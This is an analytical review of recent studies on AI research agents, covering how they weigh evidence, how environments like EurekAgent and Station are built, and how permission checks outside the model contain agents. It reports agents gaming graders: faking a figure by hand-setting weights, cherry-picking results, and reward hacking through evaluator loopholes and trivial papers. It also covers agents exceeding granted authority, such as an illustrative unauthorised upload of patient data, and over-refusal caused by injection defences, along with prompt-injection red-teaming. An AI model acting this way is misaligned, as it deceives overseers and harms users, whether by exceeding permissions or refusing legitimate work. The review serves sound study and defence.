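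The second obstacle is what the training data leave out. Chemists learn which electrolyte recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products and which families of materials several laboratories have quietly abandoned, but they rarely publish either. There is some evidence that this knowledge matters. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on unpublished failed syntheses, and it chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did. Published papers also reflect the consensus, so a model trained on them is likely to dismiss results that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out. The observation was correct and later won him a Nobel prize, but Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded it.

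Training on human preferences may narrow the range of ideas further. Developers adjust a model toward answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like what is familiar. An agent asked for new electrolytes may therefore keep proposing well-known families. To test for this narrowing, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. They converted each hypothesis to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ideas by a standard diversity measure, and asking ten different models raised this to 3.6.

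This is good evidence that consulting several models adds little variety. It does not show that preference training is the cause, since models also share much of their training data. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with their explanation. The narrowing may not be permanent. Bao and Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning converged on similar ideas, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. But every model was much less likely than people to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist.

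The last obstacle is the lack of feedback from physical experiments. Most benchmarks reward one correct prediction and don't test whether an agent changes its plans after a disappointing measurement. Suppose a simulation predicts that an electrolyte will conduct well, but the real sample conducts poorly. The simulation may have left out the resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains. An agent rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might drop the material instead of using the mismatch to improve the simulation. Bisht and colleagues also point out that only 736 of the 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had been made independently when its paper appeared. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the figure shows how far testing lags behind prediction rather than how often the predictions fail.

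Human scientists are also biased and slow to change their minds, but Bisht and colleagues respond that AI should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals try to replicate a claim and criticise it. Asking a second AI model is a weak substitute for a rival if different models make similar guesses.

### What happens when the evidence is reversed

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, use a more direct test that doesn't require labelling the reasoning. They change the data and check whether the answer changes too. They chose 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with an answer that a simple statistic can confirm. For example, a question might be which cell type a certain gene is most active in. They then made versions of each dataset with the evidence intact, removed, or reversed so that it supported a different option.

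In one run, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, PECAM1, was deleted from the dataset, and the agent was asked which gene identifies those cells. The benchmark would give full marks to the agent's answer, PECAM1, even though the agent had noticed that the gene was missing and chose it because it was "the only option left".

Agents using three recent Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83% with no data at all. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in only 61% of runs. Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy* as the share of cases in which an agent answers correctly, reacts when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure, and two GPT-5.6 models scored 33% and 35%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent on the original questions, scored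 highest, at 56%. This was partly because it often changed its answer without reporting that evidence was missing.

Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable, since a biologist who knows what PECAM1 does should be suspicious of a dataset that contradicts that knowledge. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals only slightly more often (67%) when the new pattern looked biologically ordinary.

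Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, but accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes often overrode it. This supports the claim that the model is at fault, although the fix changed the data, not the model. Remembered answers should matter less when a question is truly new, but they would do the most damage when a finding contradicts what everyone believes, as Shechtman's did.

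It is fair to object that Ríos-García and colleagues tested old models, since their version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and their version of Claude from September 2025. Zhang and Li found that much newer models still have trouble with evidence, but they measured a different kind of failure, so we can't tell from the two sets of percentages whether agents have improved.

Other recent tests suggest that the fault varies between models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggested a hypothesis to agents before they searched for information. The measured confirmation bias was 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but close to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If developers can already build models with little of this bias, it isn't inherent in language models.

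Some models make the opposite mistake and change their minds too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had reasoning models choose a series of experiments, and estimated their beliefs after each result. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of belief:

expected belief after the next result = current belief

If an agent expects the next result to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. The models broke this rule by overreacting to new data. Training a model only to revise its beliefs more often could therefore make it worse.

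Some agents also show signs of better habits. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared studies and messages. In the first of those laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents don't revise their claims, but we'd need to know how many errors they missed to say how reliable it makes them.

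### Training against simulators and keeping a record of beliefs

Bisht and colleagues suggest using scientific simulators as verifiers during training. A model could propose an electrolyte, predict how ions will move through it, and get a reward if a molecular-dynamics simulation gives the same result. Simulators can also supply the failed attempts that journals leave out. But a model would also learn the simulator's mistakes, so a simulator that omits grain boundaries would reward the model for omitting them. Ríos-García and colleagues propose that their environments could help train the reasoning process. That would address the problem more directly, but if the reward came from patterns in a reasoning trace, a model might learn to write out tests and revisions that had no effect on its answer.

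Another proposal is to give the agent a lasting record of its beliefs. Bisht and colleagues imagine a network of hypotheses, each with a probability that changes as results come in. They would also have agents register hypotheses publicly before testing them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built something similar in *EvoSCM*. Their agent keeps several rival causal models, each a set of equations describing how the quantities in an experiment affect one another. It looks for an experiment for which the models' predictions differ, and writes down each prediction before running the experiment. Afterwards it works out what each model got wrong and edits the equations responsible. It rejects any revision that no longer fits the earlier results.

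Zhao and colleagues tested this on DiscoverPhysics, where agents have to discover unfamiliar physical laws by experiment. Without retraining, success on a single attempt rose from 7% to 56% with GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 38% with the older GPT-5.4. This is the best evidence against the claim that scaffolding can't fix scientific reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues tested only minimal scaffolds, and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might do better. A base model that handles evidence badly on its own may still follow a strict procedure that makes it confront each failed prediction.

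A record alone may not be enough. The system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) ties every change of belief to a piece of evidence, yet its agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Those hypotheses may all have been right, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough, but the record at least lets a reader investigate.

### Learning science by replicating papers

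*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to train the model itself. Its task collection, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a small share of a graphics processor to reproduce the finding. Papers rarely give every detail and the original experiment is often too big to run in an hour, so the agent has to decide what matters and design a smaller experiment.

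No program can determine for certain whether a replication is good, so a language model grades it. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a marking scheme for each task without seeing the missing figure. A second agent, running on GPT-5.5, then compares the replication with the original figure, reads the code and trace, and can rerun the experiment. It gives marks for matching the figure, supporting the paper's claim, testing what the paper describes, using the computing budget well, and behaving with integrity.

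Falck and colleagues used these grades to train Faraday, an agent built on a model with 27 billion parameters. In each round, Faraday attempted a task eight times, and the training made the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Faraday decides what to investigate and whether to accept the result, but leaves most of the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

One task was to train a network to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, nudged the network toward the desired rhythm and then picked a favourable point in training to report results from.

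Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from scientific fields absent from its training. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement by rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback each time, but this barely helped. This result supports training the model, though a better prompt is a much weaker intervention than EvoSCM's belief-tracking procedure.

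The main doubt is that Faraday may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly, since the same kind of judge was used both to train it and to measure its success. On tasks that Falck and colleagues selected because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts. The judge and an expert therefore put a pair of attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts didn't agree much with each other either, with a correlation of 0.30.

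In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, well above chance. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge already gave Faraday a large lead so, as they note, the result can't show whether people prefer Faraday in general. The judge's separate marks also only partly support the claim that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist. Faraday did better than Claude at matching the figure, supporting the claim and running thorough experiments, but only equalled Claude on scientific integrity and on testing what the paper described.

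## The view that the research environment should carry the burden

Training a system like Faraday requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power. Changing the files, tools and graders around a model is usually cheaper, and it also works for models that only their developers can retrain. Xin and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that researchers should now focus on this approach. They call it *environment engineering*, which means designing a model's surroundings to make good research easy and block tampering or harm.

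Xin and colleagues start from the progress of general-purpose coding agents. Earlier research systems such as AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist-v2 followed prescribed workflows, which can be effective but build in their designers' assumptions about research. On ResearchClawBench, a set of 40 research tasks in ten fields, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex did better on their own than every specialised research system in the comparison. Xin and colleagues reason that if agents can already plan their own research, the bottleneck has shifted from the workflow to the environment the agents work in.

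An agent that is free to plan might cheat by reading the test answers, editing a score file or ignoring a rule in its prompt. Xin and colleagues doubt that better prompts can reliably prevent this. They borrow an idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who in 1979 described environments by their *affordances*, the actions they make possible for a particular creature, "either for good or ill". A staircase makes climbing possible for an adult but not for a baby. Similarly, a file of test answers in a nearby folder makes no difference to a program that follows fixed steps, but a capable agent can find and use it. An environment that was safe for earlier agents may therefore become unsafe as agents grow more capable.

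The designer's job is then to remove harmful affordances and add useful ones, such as accurate feedback and a record of earlier attempts. Xin and colleagues compare the agent to a capable PhD student, who benefits more from accountability, freedom and good supervision than from minute-by-minute instructions.

### One run of EurekAgent

EurekAgent, the system built to test this idea, uses Claude Code with GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model. The user supplies a description of the problem, the required format for solutions, a hidden grading program, and limits on time and money. In the circle-packing problem, for example, the agents have to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

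In the first session, the agent reads the instructions, installs the software it needs and checks that the grading service works. If the instructions are ambiguous or something is broken, it can stop and ask a person for help. Otherwise it writes a summary for later sessions.

Next, a proposal session has 20 minutes to come up with up to three hypotheses. The agent can study the best solutions so far, read the code behind them and search the web for related work. It describes each hypothesis in enough detail for another session to implement it.

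Up to three implementation sessions then run in parallel, each starting from one hypothesis in its own workspace. For circle packing, they have two hours to write code, submit solutions, look at the scores and improve the code. They can depart from their hypothesis if the scores suggest something better. At the end, the system ranks all valid submissions and adds them to a shared history, which the next proposal session reads. Circle packing had at most five of these rounds, or 15 implementation sessions over about 12 hours.

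This loop is still a workflow, though a loose one. It makes the agents spread out over several ideas and then pool what they have learned, but lets them choose their methods. Part of EurekAgent is therefore an ordinary scaffold, which makes it harder to tell how much of its success comes from the environment.

### What each part of the environment blocks

Xin and colleagues divide the environment into permissions, artifacts, budgets and human supervision. The permissions are mainly meant to protect research integrity. Besides the sealed container and the separate grader, EurekAgent protects the official score files. Only the system can update them, and it blocks any agent's attempt to edit them, so an agent can't award itself a better score.

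Agents working in the same round can't see each other's solutions either. Without this rule, all three might copy the first idea that scored well and abandon ideas that needed more time. An agent also can't see any graphics processors (GPUs) until it requests one through a helper program, which reserves that GPU for a single session. This stops agents from competing for the same GPU, which could also spoil a speed measurement.

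Within these limits, agents can still install Python packages, run shell commands, browse the web and read everything from earlier rounds.

"Artifacts" are the files that a run leaves behind. An agent starting a new session has no memory of previous ones, so without a shared record it might repeat failed experiments or lose a good solution. EurekAgent saves the hypotheses, code, scores and web searches in a common folder. The agents also use Git, a program that records versions of files, and have to describe each solution and what changed since the last one. A person can later trace how a result came about, and the saved web searches help show whether an idea came from somebody else's work.

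Budgets prevent other failures, such as an agent exploring until its time runs out and having nothing to hand in. EurekAgent lets agents check the clock, and if a deadline is near and required files are missing, it prompts them to stop exploring and write the files. It also tracks spending but doesn't show it to the agents. When the money runs out, the system ends the run and preserves the workspace. It can resume an interrupted run from the saved files.

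EurekAgent has a web page where human supervisors can see the scores over time, the best solutions, the remaining budget and full transcripts. A second display shows live sessions and lets the user send messages to the agents. These tools are meant to keep agents from pursuing a misguided approach for hours because nobody could see what was happening. They only help if somebody looks, and Xin and colleagues did not test how often a supervisor would notice a problem.

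### Records with small margins

EurekAgent's records beat the earlier ones by the following margins, and it also won more medals than its rivals in a set of machine-learning competitions:

| Task | EurekAgent | Best earlier AI | Best earlier human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635999 | 2.635986 | about 2.634 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380870 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
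| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.502861 | 1.502863 | 1.509730 |
| GPU program, in microseconds (lower is better) | 2005 | 2248 | 2096 |
| Medals in seven competitions | 6 | 5 | not applicable |

In the Erdős problem, we divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each whole number k, we count the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by k. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible, and the score is that count divided by n when n is very large. The autocorrelation problem asks for a non-negative function that gives the tightest bound on a constant describing such functions when combined with themselves. On all three mathematical problems, EurekAgent improved on the best earlier AI result by less than 0.002%, at an average cost of less than $17 per problem.

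The GPU result is a larger improvement. The task was to speed up a matrix operation called TriMul on Nvidia's A100 processor. The official competition had closed, so Xin and colleagues downloaded the leading entries and timed them on the same A100 as EurekAgent's. They used the original tests, ran every program ten times after a warm-up, and shuffled the order each time. EurekAgent's best program had a median time of 2005 microseconds, 4.3% faster than the best human entry.

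This was a fair way to compare the finished programs, but EurekAgent may have had an advantage if its agents had tuned their code on the same machine. Its four best programs all beat the human entry, which Xin and colleagues take as evidence that the result wasn't luck. But the four aren't independent successes, because they all came from one run in which later sessions could build on earlier solutions.

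The competitions come from MLE-Bench, which tests agents on past contests from the machine-learning site Kaggle. Xin and colleagues sampled two easy, two medium and three hard contests from a list of 22, judging difficulty by how often earlier agents had won medals. EurekAgent won medals in six of the seven, five of them gold, so it won medals in at least two of the three hard contests. Earlier agents had medal rates of 0.4% in two of the hard contests.

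Five rival systems each won medals in about five of the seven contests, so EurekAgent's lead is one contest. EurekAgent also had only one attempt at each contest. An agent with a 5-in-7 chance of a medal in each would win at least six medals 36% of the time. Where a rival had several runs, Xin and colleagues used the top of its reported range, which if anything makes the comparison harder for EurekAgent. They do not say whether the scores the agents saw during a run came from the same test data that decided the medals. If they did, the agents could have used the scores to tune their solutions to the test data without seeing the data itself.

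### The tolerance in circle packing

The smallest improvements depend on exactly how the grader works. In circle packing, the grader allows a tolerance of 0.000001 when it checks whether circles overlap or cross the edge of the square. Computers round their calculations, so a grader without tolerance might reject a valid packing.

This tolerance has a value in points, which Xin and colleagues don't calculate. Take any packing that obeys the rules exactly, and increase every radius by 0.0000005. Two circles that used to touch now overlap by 0.000001, which the grader still accepts. Over all 26 circles, the gain is

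26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013

The improvement over the earlier record is

2.635999 − 2.635986 = 0.000013

In other words, the tolerance alone is worth as much as the whole reported gain.

That doesn't prove EurekAgent's record comes from the tolerance. The earlier record, set by a system called ThetaEvolve, used the same tolerance, so its score may include some of the same benefit. Xin and colleagues deliberately chose a comparison under the same rule, and EurekAgent scored higher. But we can't tell from the scores whether EurekAgent found a better arrangement of circles or just made fuller use of the permitted overlap.

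We can also shrink EurekAgent's packing until it is an exact solution. If we reduce each radius by 0.0000005, no circles overlap and the sum of the radii falls to 2.635986. Some circles may still cross the edge of the square by up to 0.0000005, so we also have to shrink the whole arrangement by about one part in a million, which lowers the sum to about 2.635983. An exact solution at least that good therefore exists, but 2.635983 is slightly less than ThetaEvolve's published score, and we don't know how much of that score came from overlap.

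Rescoring both packings without a tolerance would settle the question, and Xin and colleagues have published their packing. Hiding the grader would not have helped, because an agent can benefit from a loose rule without reading or changing the grading code. The environment's designer also has to decide what should earn a point, and small flaws in that decision matter most when agents' results differ only in the sixth decimal place.

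### Does the environment deserve the credit?

Xin and colleagues suggest that environment engineering alone can produce breakthroughs without retraining the model. Their results beat mathematical records held by two systems that kept training their models during the search, which shows that retraining wasn't necessary. To show that the environment made the difference, they would also have to run the same model on the same problems with parts of the environment removed, and they don't report doing so.

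Another possible explanation is that GLM-5.1 is simply better at these problems. ThetaEvolve used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the system behind the other two mathematical records used the older GPT-OSS-120B. This explanation is less convincing for the competitions, where the rivals used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

EurekAgent's proposal sessions could also search the web for existing solutions. An agent that starts from a published record has a much easier task than one that has to rediscover it. This is a legitimate way to do research, and in Xin and colleagues' terms web access is part of the environment. But the environment would then be helping by supplying earlier answers rather than by helping the agent think of new ones.

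Even a comparison of runs with and without the safeguards would need more than final scores. Agents that could rewrite the grader might raise their reported scores, so high scores are no evidence that the safeguards work. A useful experiment would count how often agents tried to tamper and how often they succeeded, and have an independent grader rescore every result. Xin and colleagues report no such counts.

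The barriers are justified even without the records, though. An agent that can't write to a score file can't forge its score, whatever model it uses and however badly it reasons. This is the strongest argument for environment engineering, and it concerns the integrity of results more than the ability to find them.

### A simulated scientific community

EurekAgent works on problems with a score, but many scientific questions don't have one. Station, an environment developed at the company DualverseAI, lets agents work on such questions with even less direction. It began as a system for problems with clear scores. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced it as a simulated scientific community in which agents read one another's papers, form hypotheses, run experiments and publish results, with no central system coordinating them.

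The environment consists of virtual rooms. Agents request experiments in the Research Center, where a coding assistant writes and runs the code. They publish papers in the Archive Room after another AI agent reviews them. They can also send private mail, post in a public forum or hold a group conversation. In each time step, called a tick, every agent receives information and gives one response.

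An agent stays for at most 150 ticks, and then a new one replaces it. The new agent can inherit the name and private notes of an agent that has left, which lets a line of research continue. For its first 20 ticks, it cannot access other agents or their papers. Like the separation between EurekAgent's parallel sessions, this may keep agents from all settling on the same idea too early.

In August 2026 Station's developers reported new mathematical results on five of the problems they had given it. One problem is how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the agents found new exact arrangements of 604 spheres. They also found an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems.

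Station's agents substantially improved the lower bound on the constant in the Erdős overlap problem. This complements EurekAgent's result, an example showing that the constant is at most 0.380870. A lower bound requires a proof that no example can do better than a certain value. Station's agents produced theorems and explanations as well as numerical examples, and the developers released the proofs, the code for checking them and the agents' full dialogues.

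### Research without a score

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) address the harder case of questions for which no program can measure progress, so agents must judge what is worth doing. They worry about the *streetlight effect*, named after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. An agent might choose a question because it is easy and then conclude that it is important.

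Two additions to Station are meant to discourage this. In the first, one agent becomes a Supervisor, which approves the other agents' research proposals and holds them to their chosen direction for at least 60 ticks. It can't suggest topics or run experiments, and it is instructed to refuse nearly all early requests to change direction. The second, Meta Reflection, requires each agent to review its own work every 50 ticks from the point of view of an outside expert.

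To test the new version, Du and Chung took research questions from three recent machine-learning papers and hid the papers' findings. The first paper was about whether a neural network that had learned a box-pushing game makes plans. The second was about whether the outputs of language models have a simple mathematical structure, and the third was about how recurrent networks, which process information step by step, remember when something happened. Du and Chung broke each paper's findings into 10 to 12 specific claims before the runs began. Six agents using three companies' models then worked for 300 ticks without internet access, and an AI judge checked how many of the claims their final report stated and supported with evidence.

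| Source of the question | Station | Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist-v2 (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory for time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. An author of the game paper graded six of the reports on that question without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the AI judge on 64 of 66 decisions. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average, and The AI Scientist-v2 usually generated more text than Station, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain their low scores.

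Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, since the game paper appeared in April 2025 and the models' training data run as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the other systems used the same families of models and still found little, and that an agent gets credit for a claim only if it supplies evidence. This reasonably defends the comparison between systems, but it doesn't show that Station would do as well on a question nobody had answered. Chung also co-wrote the game paper, on which Station did best, so this test was not fully independent of the people who built the system.

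### What made Station better?

Unlike Xin and colleagues, Du and Chung tested the effect of removing part of their environment. Without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station's score on the game question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The biggest losses were in findings that required agents to build on their own earlier discoveries. For example, agents without these additions could still locate the network's representations of future moves, but they were less likely to then manipulate them to see whether the network's plan changed.

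This is evidence that surroundings can affect the quality of research. But it comes from three runs on one question, and because Du and Chung removed both additions at once, we can't tell which mattered. Also, GPT-5.5 writes the reflections in Meta Reflection whatever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had noticed that GPT agents judged research more rigorously. Part of the improvement might therefore come from GPT-5.5's judgment rather than the pause for reflection.

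Even with both additions removed, Station did far better than the other systems on this question. The additions account for about 18 percentage points of its nearly 57-point lead over the best of them. The rest could come from the shared library of papers, the mixture of models, the longer-lived agents or something else. Du and Chung say they can't attribute the lead to decentralisation, since the systems also differ in their models and workflows. They point out that the comparison already took 50 runs and more than 3,400 hours of experiments, so testing every part separately would take many more.

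It is also unclear how much persistence helped. Projects lasted 67 ticks on average with the additions and 55.5 without them, but the Supervisor's job was to keep agents from switching. Across all three questions, Station reached 61.2% by tick 100 and gained only 1.5 points in the remaining 200 ticks. If agents benefit from staying with a problem, most of the benefit in these tests came early.

### Discoveries that needed checking from outside

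Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without hidden answers. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait to another model through unrelated training data. For example, if a model that prefers cats writes strings of digits, a second model trained on them comes to prefer cats too. The experiments used LoRA, a training method that takes little compute and adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added.

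The agents found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and failed at high ones. A human team, Nief and colleagues, independently reported the same pattern, which seemed to confirm the finding. Feng then showed that the pattern disappears when the learning rate suits each rank and there is enough training data. The agents and the human team may both have mistaken a consequence of their settings for a fact about subliminal learning.

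Station's agents then found something that Du and Chung believe is new. Before any training, the second model chose cats 6% of the time. Training all 28 layers at a high rank left it choosing them only 4% of the time, but training only the first 14 raised this to 30%. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with five animals and saw an improvement each time. They still don't know how far the result depends on the learning rate and the amount of data, the same uncertainty that undermined the earlier finding.

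The second question was how to stop models that interpret images from describing things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving the output of certain components in the last two layers while the model reads the prompt. On the 40 examples they had, this increased the number of correct answers from 28 to 35. When Du and Chung tried it on the same model with 1,000 other examples, accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models improved by 1.2 to 12.7 points. The idea seems to work, but the agents' small test gave a poor estimate of the size of the improvement.

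In both cases the simulated community produced a promising idea, and people outside it found out how far the idea could be trusted. Station's internal papers are reviewed by another AI model, but it works from the authors' description of their results, so its review can't replace testing on a new dataset.

### Judging what is worth knowing

A community can also give its members new things to exploit. In their instructions for Meta Reflection, Du and Chung warn that Station's agents have often engaged in reward hacking, such as looking for loopholes in an evaluator, publishing trivial or flawed papers to appear productive, and writing endless diagnostic tools for minor problems. In Gibson's terms, the Archive Room has affordances for good and ill, since it lets agents build on each other's work but also makes publication a goal they can pursue for its own sake.

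Du and Chung try to address this problem by asking agents to reflect on it. EurekAgent favors barriers, which are harder to ignore. But a barrier needs a clear rule, so file permissions can stop an agent from editing a score file but not from writing a dull paper.

The agents often chose poor questions. An author of the game paper rated 24 of their research proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Most focused on details that would reveal little about whether the network plans. One person can't settle which questions are interesting, and the agents might have valued something the author overlooked. Still, Du and Chung accept that poor judgment remains a serious limitation.

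The question about memory shows how research can go wrong even when an agent does competent work. The original paper explained how networks represent time and why they forget. Station's agents had not been given a score, and they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, probably because that gave them a number to increase. Du and Chung suggest that light guidance from people could help agents choose better questions, though relying on it would limit how much research the agents could do on their own.

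## The case for putting safety outside the model

An agent that picks a dull question wastes computing time, but one with access to real systems can also delete records, spend money or leak private data. Li and Zhao argue that training can't reliably prevent such harm, so software outside the model should check each action against what the user has allowed. Ng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a survey of past failures.

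### The argument from authority

Li and Zhao separate harmful text from harmful actions. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous whoever asks for them, so developers can label such text and train a model not to write it. A command to delete a user's account is different. The same command is routine if an administrator wants the account gone and harmful if nobody authorised the deletion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

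1. Whether an agent's action is harmful depends on whether it uses more authority than the user granted.
2. The text that the model sees doesn't show how much authority the user granted.
3. Training can only teach a model to respond to what it sees, so it can't guarantee that an agent stays within its authority.
4. A check at the point of action can guarantee this, because it can hold a record of the user's permissions and compare every action with it.

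The model may be unable to identify who wrote an instruction. In a *prompt injection* attack, for example, a web page may contain text that looks like an order from the agent's user.

Li and Zhao would base agent safety on least privilege rather than refusal. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle for computer systems in 1975. Least privilege limits how far an action can reach, instead of only allowing or refusing it.

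On this view, a safe action does what the user wanted, stays within the authority the user granted and doesn't follow an attacker's instructions. Most safety benchmarks measure only whether a model refuses malicious requests and accepts harmless ones, so an agent that did a harmless task with far too much access would still pass.

### Three lines of evidence

The evidence comes from three studies that Li and Zhao wrote themselves, two of them with colleagues. One examined models trained to resist prompt injection and found that they had learned to react to suspicious wording rather than malicious intent. In the worst cases, a single word associated with attacks raised the rate of false refusals by 50%, and the models rejected 90% of harmless reasoning when it came late in the prompt.

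Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models with this kind of training as agents on 97 everyday tasks, such as banking and booking travel. Models without the training failed at the first step on about 3% of tasks. Models trained with either of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign, failed at that step on 47% to 77%. The agents had not read any outside material at that point, so they can't have been reacting to an attack. A separate test measured how many of 289 attacks the models refused.

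| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | StruQ | 80.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | SecAlign | 63.9% | 26.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | None | 50.5% | 12.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | StruQ | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | SecAlign | 1.0% | 6.6% |

Both defences made Llama less useful and easier to attack. The pattern is less clear for Mistral, which refused slightly more attacks with StruQ than without it. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80%, so a failed first step usually didn't stop it from finishing. Li and Zhao later wrote that defences raised the share of tasks that ran out of time from 13% to as much as 99%, but the 13% is for Llama and the 99% is for Mistral, which ran out of time on half its tasks even without a defence.

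These models are small, and a newer defence reduced task completion much less. Llama 3.1 with Meta SecAlign completed 85.6% of the tasks, one percentage point less than undefended Llama 3. It refused 68% of attacks, compared with 80% for undefended Llama 3.1, but the mix of attacks was different, and Li and Zhao consider refusals the wrong measure for agents.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ordinary email, online shopping and file management requests, with no attacker involved. In one test, a model had to choose a *skill*, a written guide to a type of task and what it permits. To check unread counts, for example, it could choose a skill limited to folder names and counts or one for managing the whole mailbox. The models chose a more powerful skill than necessary, or gave no usable answer, in 36% to 53% of cases.

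In another test, models received a skill with its limits written out and had to say which tools they would use. They went beyond the reference answer or gave no usable answer in 45% to 67% of cases. When a more powerful tool needed fewer details from the model, the rate rose to between 75% and 98%.

Li and Zhao conclude that models consistently err toward too much authority, but the figures are more mixed. The failure rate leaves out answers that used too little authority. By subtraction, these made up 26.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers in the tool test. Li and Zhao also counted any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, whether or not it gave the agent more power. On the shopping tasks, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time.

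FORTIS also provides evidence against the claim that the model can't see what the user has allowed. In the tool test, the model could read its limits and often exceeded them anyway. Li and colleagues reason that models treat written limits as advice, so software has to enforce them. But if the limits can appear in the text the model reads, developers could try to train models to obey them, so the failures may be a weakness of current models rather than a permanent barrier.

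Li and colleagues also didn't tell the models to prefer the least powerful option, because they wanted to see what models do by default. The results therefore don't show how well models would follow such an instruction. When a request made the necessary access nearly explicit, the models failed the skill test in only 3% to 17% of cases.

The claim about guarantees is easier to defend, because training makes a bad action less likely, while a fixed rule gives the same result every time. However, the rule can only enforce permissions that someone has written correctly.

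### An agent with patient data

Suppose a hospital researcher asks an agent to find out whether a drug raises the risk of kidney damage. The agent is allowed to read a folder of patient records, run statistics on them and save the results. When its statistics package crashes, it tries to upload the records to an online analysis service.

A model trained to refuse might recognise the medical data and stop, or it might treat the upload as an ordinary workaround for a technical problem, especially if the file has an uninformative name and contains only codes and numbers. The file doesn't show whether the hospital has a contract with the service. The same uncertainty could make the model refuse a legitimate transfer to the hospital's own computing centre.

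Software can enforce permission rules without guesswork. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a signed "passport" listing what it may do, including which internet domains it may contact and whether it may handle personal data. Before each tool call, software compares the request with the passport. It would block this upload because the service isn't on the list, and tell the agent why, so the agent could repair the statistics package instead. The specification also allows the software to refer a request to a person, but the reference version had not implemented this as of March 2026.

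Uchibeke, whose company developed the system, tested it by offering a $5,000 bounty to attackers. Under loose permissions, they manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under strict permissions, none of 879 attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that a rule can hold when the model's judgment fails. But a rule that blocked every request would also stop every attack, so readers also need to know how many legitimate requests the strict rules blocked.

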